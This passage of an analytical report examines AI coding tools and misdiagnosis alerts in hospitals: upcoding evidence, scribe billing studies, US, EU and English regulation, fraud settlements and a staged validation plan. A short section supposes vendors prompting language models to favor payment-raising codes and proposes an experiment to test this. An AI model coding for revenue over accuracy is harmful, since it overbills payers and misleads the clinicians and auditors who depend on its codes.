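BCBSA's public article comes closer to such a comparison. Its analysts reviewed hospitals that had disclosed using AI or whose vendors had disclosed it. At one facility, the complexity rating rose by 6.7% after the announcement, compared with 0.9% at other facilities in the same state. One facility is very little evidence, especially as the article doesn't explain how the analysts chose it. The analysts then looked nationwide for hospitals with the same pattern as known AI users. If they counted those hospitals as probable users because their coded complexity had risen, their reasoning was circular.

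An announcement also doesn't show when or how a hospital uses an AI tool. The hospital may switch it on months later, or in only one department. Some of the products draft notes from recorded conversations, while others search finished charts for billable diagnoses, and the two types could affect coding differently. Hospitals that announced nothing may use AI too. BCBSA cites a 2023 survey in which 46% of hospitals and health systems used AI for billing, coding and claims.

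The timing of the rise only partly matches the adoption of AI. At the fast-growing 10% of hospitals, the complex share had already reached 54.2% by the last quarter of 2023, so 7.4 points of the 13-point rise came in the years that Wennberg and colleagues treat as a baseline before significant AI adoption. A few hospitals may have adopted AI early, but the upward trend is much older than language models. Wennberg and colleagues cite a study that found that severity codes rose from 2012 to 2016 although patients were not sicker, and federal auditors who found a similar trend in Medicare from 2014 to 2019.

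Vendors provide some of the clearest evidence that the tools raise payments. Wennberg and colleagues list vendor announcements, including a 4% increase in coding complexity at John Muir Health (Ambience), a 5.1% increase in revenue at Mercyhealth (Arintra), and $11.3 million a year in new revenue at McLaren Health Care (SmarterDx). Unlike the insurers' claims, these figures connect a named product to a named hospital. However, vendors choose which customers to advertise, and the extra revenue could come from correct codes.

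BCBSA's executives are more cautious than some of the headlines. Luke Chalker, a senior vice president, told CNBC that "multiple factors contribute to coding intensity" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's news summary, *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add*, 2026). Razia Hashmi, who heads clinical affairs, allowed for "an element of correct coding" but thought technology-assisted upcoding was more likely (Muoio, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*, 2026).

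### The hospitals' and vendors' replies

Hospitals' defenders object to using transfusion as the test of whether anemia is real. Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association, an organization for hospital finance staff, says in HFMA's *Payer study* (2026) that doctors manage many cases after childbirth with iron, other drugs or observation. In RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, Cheryl Ericson, a documentation specialist at a consulting firm, argues that the coding rules do not require treatment, so an insurer that demands a transfusion is adding its own rule.

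They are right about individual patients. The surgical patient in the earlier example had no transfusion, so she would count toward the gap between diagnosis and treatment in the insurers' analysis, even though her D62 code was arguably correct. But the objection doesn't explain why the gap grew. Mild anemia after childbirth was presumably about as common in 2022 as in 2025, so if hospitals began to code it three times as often, the increase came from a change in how they coded. Whether the old or the new coding was wrong is still in dispute.

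Vendors say the old coding was wrong and their tools correct years of under-documentation, according to *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026). The low starting rate of D62 at the fast-growth hospitals partly supports this claim, as does the undercoding that researchers found in Denmark and Madrid. But Ericson concedes that some hospitals may report D62 too often and that some consulting companies have stretched the criteria. She would not query a surgeon about anemia if the only response to it had been a routine daily blood count.

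Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate, but that some raise the payment without changing the patient's care. If the rules allow such a code, it is not an error under condition 2. An insurer may reasonably object to paying more for it, but the fault lies in the payment system.

The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to sicker patients. It cites an older population, more chronic disease and a 5% increase between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick patients are. But that index is an average of DRG weights, which depend on the codes, so upcoding would also raise it. Aging is also a weaker explanation here than it would be for Medicare, because the first analysis used commercial claims and most Americans move to Medicare at 65.

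The association's other explanation, that simpler care has moved out of hospitals, is more convincing. Suppose 37 of every 100 stays are complex, and 7.5 of the simple ones move to outpatient clinics:

37 / (100 − 7.5) = 40%

This reproduces the whole increase in the September analysis without any change in coding or in patients' health. The cost formula would show extra spending even though the insurers were paying for fewer stays. But a shift to outpatient care cannot explain the maternity figures, because few births have moved there. It also cannot explain the jump in particular diagnoses among patients having the same bowel operation.

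The changes to coding guidelines that the hospital association mentions are also a poor explanation for the maternity figures, because national rules apply to every hospital and D62 rose mostly at some. Local changes in care are more plausible. Ericson points to safety measures against severe bleeding in childbirth, which followed a 2019 report. A hospital that began looking harder for blood loss would probably diagnose more anemia without giving many more transfusions, whether or not it used AI. So would a hospital that hired consultants or installed older software that flags low hemoglobin. Claims data don't show whether a rise came from one of these changes or from a language model.

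### Coding before and after AI note-taking

AI scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the note, can affect bills without proposing codes, because a fuller note can justify a higher code. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, a peer-reviewed study, compared 698 physicians who used a scribe with 867 who did not, over 1.2 million outpatient visits in one health system. The researchers knew which physicians had adopted the tool, so the study avoids the main weakness of the insurers' analyses. They measured how much each group's billing changed, so a trend that affected both groups equally would cancel out. Before adoption, the two groups' billing had followed similar trends.

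The study measured billing in relative value units (RVUs), which Medicare uses to price physicians' work. With a scribe, physicians billed 0.04 more RVUs per visit (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.07) and 1.81 more per week. They also saw 0.80 more patients a week, an increase of 2.8% according to UCSF, which implies about 29 visits a week. The higher billing per visit would then contribute

0.04 × 29 ≈ 1.2 RVUs a week

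That is about two-thirds of the weekly gain, although the confidence interval runs from a third to all of it. The study could not establish whether physicians provided more services or only documented and coded the same services more fully.

The gain is worth about $3,044 a year per physician at Medicare prices, according to *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs* (Becker's Physician Leadership). Wennberg and colleagues cite a scribe vendor that advertises $13,000 per clinician. Commercial insurers generally pay more than Medicare, but that is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

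Insurers did not deny a larger share of the scribe users' claims. UCSF takes this as a sign that the notes met insurers' standards, but insurers can pay a claim without reading the note. The physicians had volunteered to use the scribe, and some may have wanted to change how they worked anyway.

ACDIS's *AI scribes indicate a shift in coding intensity and reimbursement* describes a less controlled study by Trilliant Health, a market research company. At six large health systems that had announced AI scribes, the share of office visits billed at the two highest levels rose between 2018 and 2024. The rules for choosing a billing level changed in 2021, so some of the rise probably has nothing to do with AI.

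Upcoding doesn't require a conspiracy. If several health systems buy software that tends to suggest the higher billing level, their bills will rise together even if every physician acts in good faith. HFMA reports that Trilliant considers fraud an unlikely explanation because it would take a conspiracy among vendors or among physicians at unrelated health systems, but that reasoning doesn't rule out upcoding caused by software.

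Both studies concern office visits. They show that higher bills can follow AI-written notes, but they are only indirect evidence about diagnosis codes for hospital stays.

### Insurers' own use of AI

Insurers use AI to review the same claims. Chalker told CNBC that Blue Cross companies do, but that a qualified clinician always reviews clinical denials. The hospital association complains that some commercial insurers use automated rules to pay as if a case were less severe, without reading the medical record, a practice called downcoding. Both statements could be true, since an insurer might not count a reduced payment as a clinical denial.

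According to the hospital association, insurers often reverse these cuts on appeal. This shows that the insurers' software makes mistakes too, but not how many, because hospitals presumably appeal the cases they expect to win. For the same reason, denials and successful appeals aren't good reference standards for whether a code was right. A hospital that tuned its coding tool to avoid denials might only teach it which unsupported codes insurers tend to pay.

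Insurers sometimes favor more severe coding, because their Medicare Advantage plans gain from it. The hospital association cites a 2025 report from Medicare's advisory commission that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans. Hospitals and insurers therefore both have an interest in how coders use the same rules, and each accuses the other of misapplying them.

PHTI's *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026) warns that AI use by both hospitals and insurers could increase billing activity without lowering costs. Whaley calls this an "administrative arms race". This matters for an evaluation because an insurer's software update can change a hospital's revenue even if the hospital's coding tool is as accurate as before.

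### Telling better documentation from upcoding

To learn whether the added codes are correct, someone has to read the charts. The reviewers should not know which hospital a chart came from, when the patient was there or whether software proposed the code. They also need a sample from before the tool arrived, because some of the old codes were wrong too. The share of added codes that are valid is then

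(rate after × share valid after − rate before × share valid before) / (rate after − rate before)

Suppose reviewers at the fast-growth maternity hospitals found that 90% of the D62 codes from 2022 and 60% of those from 2025 were valid. By the formula, (12.3 × 0.6 − 4.0 × 0.9) / 8.3 ≈ 46% of the added codes would be valid. An audit of 2025 alone would show that most of that year's codes were right, but not that more than half of the added codes were wrong.

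Reviewers should separately judge whether the physician documented the diagnosis and whether the patient had it. If an AI scribe wrote the note, an unsupported diagnosis may appear in both the note and the claim, so comparing them would not reveal the error. Laboratory results and any recordings of the visit are a better check. Hemoglobin values would also help show whether patients became sicker. If use of code D62 (anemia from acute blood loss) triples while hemoglobin levels after childbirth stay the same, sicker patients do not explain the increase.

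To attribute a change to AI, researchers need the date each hospital switched on each product. They could then compare hospitals that had just started with similar hospitals that started a year later. If codes rise at each hospital soon after its own starting date, sicker patients and national rule changes become unlikely explanations. Researchers would still find it hard to rule out the effect of a new consultant who arrived at the same time as the software.

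Finally, an evaluation should count both the codes a tool adds and the codes it removes. Old records contain unsupported codes as well as omissions, so a tool meant to make them accurate should find both. Additions may rightly outnumber removals if undercoding was the bigger problem. But a tool that never flags a payment-raising code for review serves only to raise revenue. Claims show only the net result, so evaluators need the hospital's own logs to count additions and removals.

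### Models told to raise revenue

A vendor can influence this balance through the instructions it gives the model, and a hospital may never see those instructions. *Policy brief*, an article on AI scribes and what it calls the coding arms race, observes that vendors' marketing has moved from saving doctors time towards increasing revenue. In a July 2025 funding announcement, for example, Ambience Healthcare said its platform "drives revenue-cycle performance".

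Published experiments on whether a language model assigns higher-paying codes when told to raise revenue are hard to find. *LearnActCoder* provides indirect evidence that instructions affect coding. Written lessons given to its GPT-5 system changed the balance between extra and missed codes without significantly changing F1. However, those lessons concerned accuracy, and a model might respond differently when told to raise revenue.

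Researchers could run a fairly cheap experiment by giving a model the same records under three instructions: code accurately, find every condition that the record supports, and find every condition that raises the payment. They would run each list of codes through the payment software, and coders who did not know which instruction was used would check the codes that differed. If the third instruction produced more unsupported codes than the second, the mention of payment would probably be the cause, since the model would be told to be thorough in both cases.

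### Evidence on condition 2

Claims cannot establish condition 2, which concerns errors, because a claim does not show which codes are wrong. The maternity audit points to errors that raised payments, but it covers one hospital system that stood out for its growth, and the insurer doesn't say whether that system used AI. A hospital can test the condition much better than an insurer can, because it has the charts, the laboratory results and a record of what its software suggested.

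## What law and regulation require

US medical device law does not require a hospital to check, before using a coding tool, whether the tool's errors raise payments. If officials examine the codes, they do so after the hospital has sent the bill. But the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must review some misdiagnosis alerts before a company may sell them.

### Why coding software needs no accuracy test before sale

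FDA can regulate software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. Congress narrowed the definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. It now excludes software for the administrative support of a health care facility, including the processing of "claims or billing information", according to *Step 2*, part of FDA's online guide for developers.

A tool that turns a finished record into billing codes fits this exclusion. Its maker can sell it and later replace its model without showing FDA how often the codes are right. The exclusion depends on the software's purpose, so a tool that gets 50% of codes wrong has the same legal status as one that gets 5% wrong. The law treats coding as administrative, although wrong codes can also affect later care.

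### Coding rules with the force of law

Hospitals must still assign the correct codes. CMS and NCHS state that the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires adherence to the ICD-10-CM guidelines. The current guidelines apply from October 1, 2026 to September 30, 2027.

A diagnosis has to come from the provider, so a tool's suggestion cannot serve as one, however accurate it is. The guidelines make a few exceptions for facts that other staff record. For example, a coder may take a patient's body mass index from a dietitian's note, but the diagnosis of obesity must still come from the provider.

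The rules sometimes require coders to infer a link between conditions that no doctor wrote down. If the official index joins two conditions with the word "with", the coder treats them as related unless the record shows otherwise. High blood pressure and chronic kidney disease are one example. A tool can therefore break the rules by inferring too little as well as too much. CMS and NCHS also say that coders should review the entire record, which a tool that reads only the discharge summary cannot do.

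### Audits and the False Claims Act

Medicare's auditors request the charts behind a sample of claims and look for diagnosis codes the charts don't support. They often choose diagnoses with a history of errors. In December 2025, HHS OIG published an audit of high-risk diagnosis codes in a Humana Medicare Advantage contract in Louisiana, according to the law firm WilmerHale's alert *OIG Audit of Humana Medicare Advantage Contract Underscores Continued Scrutiny* (2025). The alert also describes continuing disputes over the audit methods.

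Audits come too late to replace testing a tool before use. The stroke audit published in May 2026 covered payments for 2021. LeadingAge's *HHS OIG Says MA Organizations Overpaid $462M* reports that HHS OIG recommended a change in procedure to prevent such overpayments. But a hospital with a faulty tool could send thousands of wrong bills before an auditor reviewed any of them.

The False Claims Act adds much larger penalties. It applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money or causes someone else to submit one, so a software vendor could be liable too. "Knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. The government does not have to prove intent to defraud. In a 2023 case about pharmacy prices, the Supreme Court held that a defendant's own beliefs at the time matter, even if someone else could reasonably have read the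 rules differently.

Suppose a hospital checks 200 codes that its tool proposed and its coders accepted, and finds 60 without support. If it corrects the bills and fixes the tool, it has probably made an honest mistake, but if it ignores the results and keeps billing, the government could argue that it knew the bills were wrong. Avoiding the check doesn't protect the hospital either, because ignoring coders' complaints about the tool may show reckless disregard. It is unclear how high an error rate a hospital can tolerate before it becomes reckless.

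The government can recover three times its loss plus a penalty for each false claim, which at 2025 rates was $14,308 to $28,619. If a hospital knowingly submitted 100 unsupported D62 codes, each worth the $5,200 in the surgical example, the bill would be:

triple damages: 100 × $5,200 × 3 = $1.56 million

penalties: 100 × $14,308 to $28,619 ≈ $1.43 million to $2.86 million

A hospital must return even an innocent overpayment, generally within 60 days of identifying it. The False Claims Act protects government programs, so it does not cover the commercial maternity claims that the Blue Cross insurers dispute. Those insurers rely mainly on their contracts and on state law.

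### Cases about prompted diagnoses

The recent settlements most relevant to language models concern diagnoses that staff or ordinary software suggested, and none mentions language models. The largest involved affiliates of Kaiser Permanente, which runs health plans and clinics. In January 2026 they agreed to pay $556 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*. The government alleged that from 2009 to 2018 Kaiser searched patients' histories for diagnoses it had not yet submitted, then sent doctors queries urging them to add these diagnoses to old visit notes. Kaiser allegedly tied bonuses to the results and ignored warnings from its own doctors and auditors.

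An AI tool can do the same chart search in seconds. The government's allegations concerned pressure on doctors and diagnoses that often had nothing to do with the visit, not the search itself. A neutral query about a condition that affected the patient's care is much easier to defend.

Florida's Villages Health System agreed to a $541.5 million settlement in August 2026. Sidley's *DOJ Continues Medicare Advantage Enforcement Focus with $541.5 Million Settlement* describes allegations that employees added codes to records months after visits, sometimes with new text that purported to document treatment, and that the doctors who had seen the patients initiated none of these changes. Software that filled in codes and supporting text without a doctor's involvement would raise the same problem.

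It seems to matter little who finds the extra diagnosis. The Department of Justice's *Medicare Advantage Provider Complete Health to Pay $14,100,000* describes allegations that a company's human coders searched the records and the company then prompted doctors to add unsupported diagnoses of depression and drug dependence. Failing to remove invalid codes can also lead to a case. The department's *AIDS Healthcare Foundation Agrees to Pay $1.44M* (2026) reports that the foundation settled allegations that it had submitted invalid codes or failed to delete them.

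Physicians Practice's *Recent False Claims Act settlement highlights emerging area of risk* (2025) reports a $45 million settlement from late 2025 over claims that a provider had manipulated the algorithm in its electronic record system to favor the best-paid code. The case concerned payment for treatment, not diagnosis codes.

HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Industry Segment-Specific Compliance Program Guidance*, issued in February 2026, identifies AI-generated prompts to physicians as potentially abusive, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. Parker Poe's *OIG Guidance Warns Physician Practices of Compliance Risks* (2026) notes that the guidance does not prohibit these prompts. The guidance is also voluntary, but a hospital that has read it would find it harder to claim later that it had not been warned of the risk.

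These cases also show a conflict between coding rules and fraud enforcement. Under the coding rules, a provider's statement that a patient has a condition is enough to code it. But the government accused Complete Health of submitting diagnoses that were not clinically valid, even though doctors had added them. The Department of Justice's *Matrix, HealthFair, and HealthFair Founder Agree to Pay $56.5M* describes similar allegations against two companies that assessed Medicare Advantage members. HealthFair's providers allegedly diagnosed some diseases from a patient's drug list or claims history alone, and diagnosed heart failure despite contrary test results.

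A language model could easily make the same mistakes, such as suggesting depression because the patient takes an antidepressant. If a doctor approves the suggestion without thinking, the code matches the note, but the government may still call the claim false. All these settlements resolved allegations without a finding of liability, so they don't establish how a court would decide. A cautious hospital would check the documentation and the clinical evidence.

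### The four-part test for alerts

Misdiagnosis alerts fall under a different part of the Cures Act. Clinical decision support software, which gives clinicians information or advice about patients, is not a device if it meets all four statutory criteria. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) and the training organization CITI Program describe them. In simplified form, the software must:

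1. not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory diagnostic devices, or patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors;
2. display or analyze medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines;
3. support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or make recommendations about them;
4. enable the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that the maker does not intend them to rely primarily on it.

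FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation of the statute. FDA issued it on January 6, 2026 to replace a 2022 version. According to Covington, critics had accused that version of adding conditions the statute does not contain. FDA's commissioner presented the change as a way to promote innovation in AI, but Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) observe in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the guidance does not specifically mention AI. They add that FDA issued it without seeking public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

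### Applying the test to the surgical patient

The alert about the surgical patient uses notes, a drug chart and a few recorded measurements, so it probably meets the first two criteria. A version that analyzed a continuous signal from a bedside monitor would probably fail the first. "Consider bleeding" is a recommendation, which the third criterion allows. A system that stopped the blood thinner by itself would go beyond supporting the surgeon's decision.

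FDA's 2022 guidance favored a list of options over a single answer. The 2026 version is more lenient about single recommendations when only one option is clinically appropriate. The experiment with radiologists suggested that a list is not necessarily safer than a single answer.

The fourth criterion is harder to apply. The surgeon can check each finding in the message against the chart but can't see how the model weighed them, and a language model's explanation may not reflect what produced its answer. Knowing how often similar alerts were right would help the surgeon decide how much to rely on this one.

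An alert is more likely to count as a medical device when it informs urgent decisions. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* lists time-critical use among the features that can bring software under FDA oversight. A surgeon who suspects active bleeding may have only minutes to act and little time to review the basis of an alert. An alert about active bleeding therefore probably needs FDA review, but one about an overdue lung scan might not.

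A developer could avoid FDA review by leaving out urgent medical conditions. The product would then send no alerts about bleeding, stroke or sepsis, and errors in diagnosing these are among the most important for it to catch under condition 3.

Even for a slower decision, the criterion concerns what the maker intends the clinician to be able to do. It does not require proof that clinicians actually check, and even the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial often did not check well enough.

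If an alert counts as a medical device, its maker usually has to show FDA that it is as safe and effective as a similar product already on the market, or seek authorization for it as a new type of device. For some products and claims, the evidence can consist of tests on past records. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) reports that FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software on January 7, 2026.

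### One product that both codes and alerts

A single product might warn the surgeon about bleeding and later suggest the diagnosis code D62 for the bill. FDA would regulate these functions separately under section 520(o)(2) of the device law. It has issued guidance under that section on products with multiple functions. According to DiMe, a digital medicine society, only the device functions belong in the company's application. FDA may still consider whether the other functions affect the safety or effectiveness of the device function. This point also appears in the decision support guidance, which Innolitics has reproduced as *2026 FDA Guidance*.

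That exception could matter if the coding function drafts "acute blood loss anemia" in the note and the alert function then reads it, because the alert function might treat the software's suggestion as the surgeon's opinion. A review of the alert function alone, using notes that people wrote, would miss this problem.

Coding software can also serve as a misdiagnosis alert. A coding query that reaches the surgeon while the patient is still in the hospital may prompt a search for bleeding, even if the vendor sells the software for billing. The software's legal status would depend largely on its intended use, as shown by its design and the vendor's marketing.

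### The European Union

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, software is generally a device if its maker intends it to provide information for diagnosing individual patients. Unlike American law, the regulation has no exemption for advice that clinicians can review. A tool that only assigns billing codes is generally not a device, because it has no medical purpose.

A misdiagnosis alert would normally be in class IIa, the second-lowest of the main risk classes, or higher. It would be in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An alert for postoperative bleeding could well be in class III. For class IIa and above, an independent organization called a notified body checks the maker's evidence.

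The maker must provide a clinical evaluation showing that the software performs as intended and that its benefits outweigh its risks, and must keep collecting data after the product goes on sale. These requirements come closer to condition 4 than the American exemption does. But the evaluation does not always have to include a trial in which clinicians act on the alerts, so a product can reach the market without direct evidence that it improves patients' health.

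The EU's AI Act adds duties for makers of AI devices that need a notified body's review. They must manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep logs, state the system's accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to remain aware of automation bias. This requirement is weak, because clinicians can know about automation bias and still accept wrong advice.

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies these duties to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2, 2028, and a month later it proposed removing medical devices from the products to which the duties apply directly. With either date, the duties do not yet apply to an alert on sale in December 2026.

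### England

England has two clinical safety standards for health software, in addition to the UK's medical device rules. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organization that uses the product. Each party must appoint a clinical safety officer (a registered clinician trained in risk management), keep a hazard log and write a safety case.

A hazard log lists what could go wrong, how severe and how likely the harm is, and what the organization will do about it. One entry for the surgical alert might be "surgeon takes the lack of an alert to mean there is no bleeding". The controls could include training and a notice on the screen. In the safety case, the organization then argues, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

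DCB0160 applies to the hospital, so hospital staff have to consider local risks that the manufacturer may not know about, such as a ward with few doctors at night. This makes the standard useful for condition 6. However, the standards largely let the manufacturer and the hospital choose the evidence. A hospital could list "a clinician reviews every alert" as a control without measuring how many wrong alerts clinicians follow.

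The standards mainly cover software that can affect patient care. They may not cover a tool that assigns codes only after discharge, though the case for covering it is stronger if its codes are added back to the record that clinicians use.

### The conditions that no regime tests

None of these rules specifically requires anyone to measure whether reviewers catch the tool's errors in practice (condition 5). The closest requirement is that device makers often have to test whether people can use their product safely. Such tests can show that a surgeon understands an alert and can dismiss it, but they need not include wrong alerts to measure how many the surgeon follows. For coding tools, the law holds hospitals responsible for the final codes but does not require them to measure how well their coders check suggestions.

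The rules also do not require a test of condition 2 before use. Audits and fraud cases can reveal errors that raise payments, but only in the claims that someone chooses to investigate. They do little to catch missed diagnoses. An auditor who checks whether submitted codes have support will not see a condition that nobody coded, so a hospital could satisfy its auditors with a tool that fails to code most suicide attempts.

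## A validation plan for each use

A hospital can test the seven safety conditions in four stages: on its own past records, in a silent trial, in supervised use, and through monitoring after release. A silent trial runs the tool on live records without showing staff its output. Later stages put more patients and bills at risk, so a tool should advance to the next stage only after passing the current one. The hospital should write down the pass marks before seeing any results, because people who have spent a year introducing a product can easily explain away a poor score.

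### What the reporting guidelines leave open

Researchers who publish such tests can follow three checklists. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) covers any use of language models in health care, including administrative work such as coding. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) covers studies that compare an AI system's output with a reference standard. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (DECIDE-AI; Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) covers the first small studies in which a system can affect patients' care.

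The checklists cover what a study should report, such as the model's version and how the researchers identified errors. They set no pass marks, and neither Vasey and colleagues nor Gallifant and colleagues treat a completed checklist as proof of good study design.

Gallifant and colleagues want every study to specify how the model compared with other models, people or benchmarks, but Vasey and colleagues consider a comparison group optional, because an early study is usually too small to show that a system improves on usual care. A hospital can do without a comparison group in its first few weeks with an alert system, but will eventually need one to show that condition 4 (acting on alerts does more good than harm) is met.

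None of the three checklists has an item on whether errors raise or lower payments, so a vendor could complete the whole TRIPOD-LLM checklist for a coding tool without testing condition 2. DECIDE-AI left out two proposed items on health economics after many comments that health economics was a separate kind of evaluation.

### What a silent trial can reveal

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials from 2015 to 2025 and reported that no formal guideline covers them. Most of the trials reported technical measures such as precision and recall. Far fewer checked the system's output against what was actually wrong with the patients. The international project CANAIRI is now writing guidance, and its leader, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to become mandatory (University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*).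 In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) argue for evaluating AI locally.

Good results on past records are not enough, because a model can still fail on new patients. *The silent trial* describes a model that detected a blocked kidney in infants. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in the original test to 0.50, no better than guessing, on new patients. The new infants differed in age and in which kidney was blocked, and the hospital had changed the format of its scans. After the team corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of silent trial data.

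*DEPLOYR* notes that silent trials also expose broken data links. They also expose tests that selected patients using information that became available only later. For example, a test of misdiagnosis alerts might leave out everyone who later moved to another hospital, but a live system can't, because nobody yet knows who those patients are.

A trial should run long enough to show changes over time. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month silent test of 1,052 admissions, with results tallied monthly.

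Withholding alerts can also put patients at risk. At Penda, one of the patients who died had seen a clinician for whom the system was running silently, so nobody saw its red alerts. A hospital could ask a physician outside the treating team to read the most urgent silent alerts each day and call the ward if a patient seems to be in danger. After a call, the trial staff would have to mark that patient's record, since the system would have influenced the patient's care.

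### The plan for coding tools

The limits in this table and in the one for alerts are examples. A hospital would have to choose its own.

| Stage | Data | Comparison and measure | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past local records | 1,000 recent stays, plus extra stays with rare codes | Tool's codes and coders' codes against blinded double review | The tool adds more unsupported codes than the coders do, or net overpayment could exceed $100 per stay |
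| Silent trial | All stays for three months, with a random sample for review | Same review, compared with the results on past records | Errors are clearly more frequent than on past records |
| Supervised use | Stays randomly assigned to coding with or without the tool | Errors on the final bills, total coding time, planted errors caught | Final bills are worse with the tool, or coders miss more planted errors that raise payment than ones that lower it |
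| Monitoring | 200 codes a month from final bills | Error rate against the rate in supervised use | The number of wrong codes passes a preset limit |

In the first stage, software lists every code that the tool would add to or remove from the hospital's original bill. Two certified coders independently judge each code against the full chart, without knowing whether the tool or the original coder chose it. A third coder settles disagreements. The reviewers also code some stays from scratch, because the list omits conditions that both the tool and the original coder missed. A physician separately judges whether the patient had each disputed condition.

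Reviewing every disputed code would be a lot of work. If a tool disagreed with coders as often as Symphony did on the intensive care records, a stay with 13 codes would produce about 13 disputed codes, and 1,000 such stays would produce about 13,000. The hospital could instead review every disputed code in a random 300 stays and, in the rest, only the disputed codes that change the payment.

The payment software then prices each stay twice:

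payment bias = average of (payment with the tool's codes − payment with the correct codes)

It has to price whole stays, since the effect of one code depends on the others. The two hypothetical tools from the earlier comparison each mispriced 100 of 1,000 stays by $3,000. Tool A's errors canceled out, and Tool B overcharged by $240 per stay on average. The 95% confidence interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations divided by the square root of the number of stays:

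Tool A: $0 ± 1.96 × $949 / √1,000, or −$59 to $59

Tool B: $240 ± 1.96 × $918 / √1,000, or $183 to $297

With a limit of $100, Tool A passes and Tool B fails. With only 300 stays, the upper end of Tool A's interval would be $107, and the hospital would need to review more stays before approving it. Tool A still produces 100 wrong bills, so the plan sets a separate limit on unsupported codes. A false or missing code for a suicide attempt may not change the payment, so the hospital should also report results for a short list of codes that matter for reasons other than payment.

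A random sample contains few rare codes. Yock and colleagues therefore drew 50 notes from each of three groups, defined by how rare each note's rarest code was. Even so, the 95% interval for their freer agent's score on rare codes ran from 30% to 41%. Results for a single code are even less certain. If a tool finds all 20 cases of a rare disease, its true recall could still be as low as 86%, because a tool with that recall would find all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86^20). Where the hospital has too few cases to test a code, coders can look for that condition without relying on the tool.

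For supervised use, the hospital tests the final bills, which the large trial in Taiwan mostly did not do. To measure whether coders catch mistakes, the hospital can plant wrong suggestions, such as 100 that would raise the payment and 100 that would lower it. If coders catch 60 of those that raise the payment and 80 of those that lower it, the difference is 20 points, with a confidence interval from about 8 to 32, and the tool fails. Software must remove any planted code that a coder accepts before the bill goes out.

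The hospital should time the whole task, including checking the codes. In a pilot described in *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026), 22 radiologists gave ICD-10 coding a median rating of 9.0 for its potential but only 3.5 for the time it saved. They found that verifying the codes took nearly as long as looking them up. If a tool saves much more time than this, people may have stopped checking its codes.

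Each October, the hospital has to test the tool again with the new code list. Past records contain no examples of the new codes, so coders need to find recent stays whose notes describe the conditions these codes cover and recode them. The tool should find the new codes and propose no deleted ones, but keep using the old list for patients discharged before October 1. The hospital should also rerun the pricing test, because a change in payment weights can make a once harmless error expensive.

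### The plan for misdiagnosis alerts

| Stage | Data | Comparison and measure | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past local records | Random visits, with everything recorded after the alert time hidden | Alerts against blinded physician review | There are more than five false alerts per true alert |
| Silent trial | 10,000 consecutive visits | Review of all flagged visits and a random sample of the others | Sensitivity for serious errors could be below 50%, or most true alerts come too late |
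| Supervised use | Clinicians randomly assigned to work with or without alerts | Patient outcomes, diagnoses changed for better or worse | A safety board links serious harm to an alert, or the trial cannot rule out 0.5 percentage points more treatment failure |
| Monitoring | Monthly samples of visits with and without alerts | Missed errors, false alerts and responses, against supervised use | Any of these passes a preset limit |

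The limit of five false alerts suits a hospital whose clinicians judge that an average true alert does at least five times as much good as an average false alert does harm. The hospital can correct this estimate once it has seen how clinicians respond during supervised use.

### Estimating the missed errors

Suppose a system running silently flags 1,350 of 10,000 visits, and physicians confirm an error in 400 of them. The physicians also read a random 500 of the 8,650 unflagged records and find six errors. Then:

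missed errors ≈ 8,650 × 6 / 500 ≈ 104

sensitivity ≈ 400 / (400 + 104) ≈ 79%

Six errors are a small basis for this estimate. The exact 95% confidence interval for 6 out of 500 is 0.44% to 2.59%, which corresponds to between 38 and 224 missed errors among the unflagged visits:

lowest sensitivity ≈ 400 / (400 + 224) ≈ 64%

highest sensitivity ≈ 400 / (400 + 38) ≈ 91%

For serious errors alone, the interval is wider. If 100 of the 400 confirmed errors and two of the six missed ones are serious, the estimate is 74%, with an interval of 45% to 96%. The system would not pass yet, because the lower end is below the 50% limit. If the physicians read 2,000 unflagged records and found eight serious errors, the same rate, the interval would narrow to about 59% to 87% and the system would pass.

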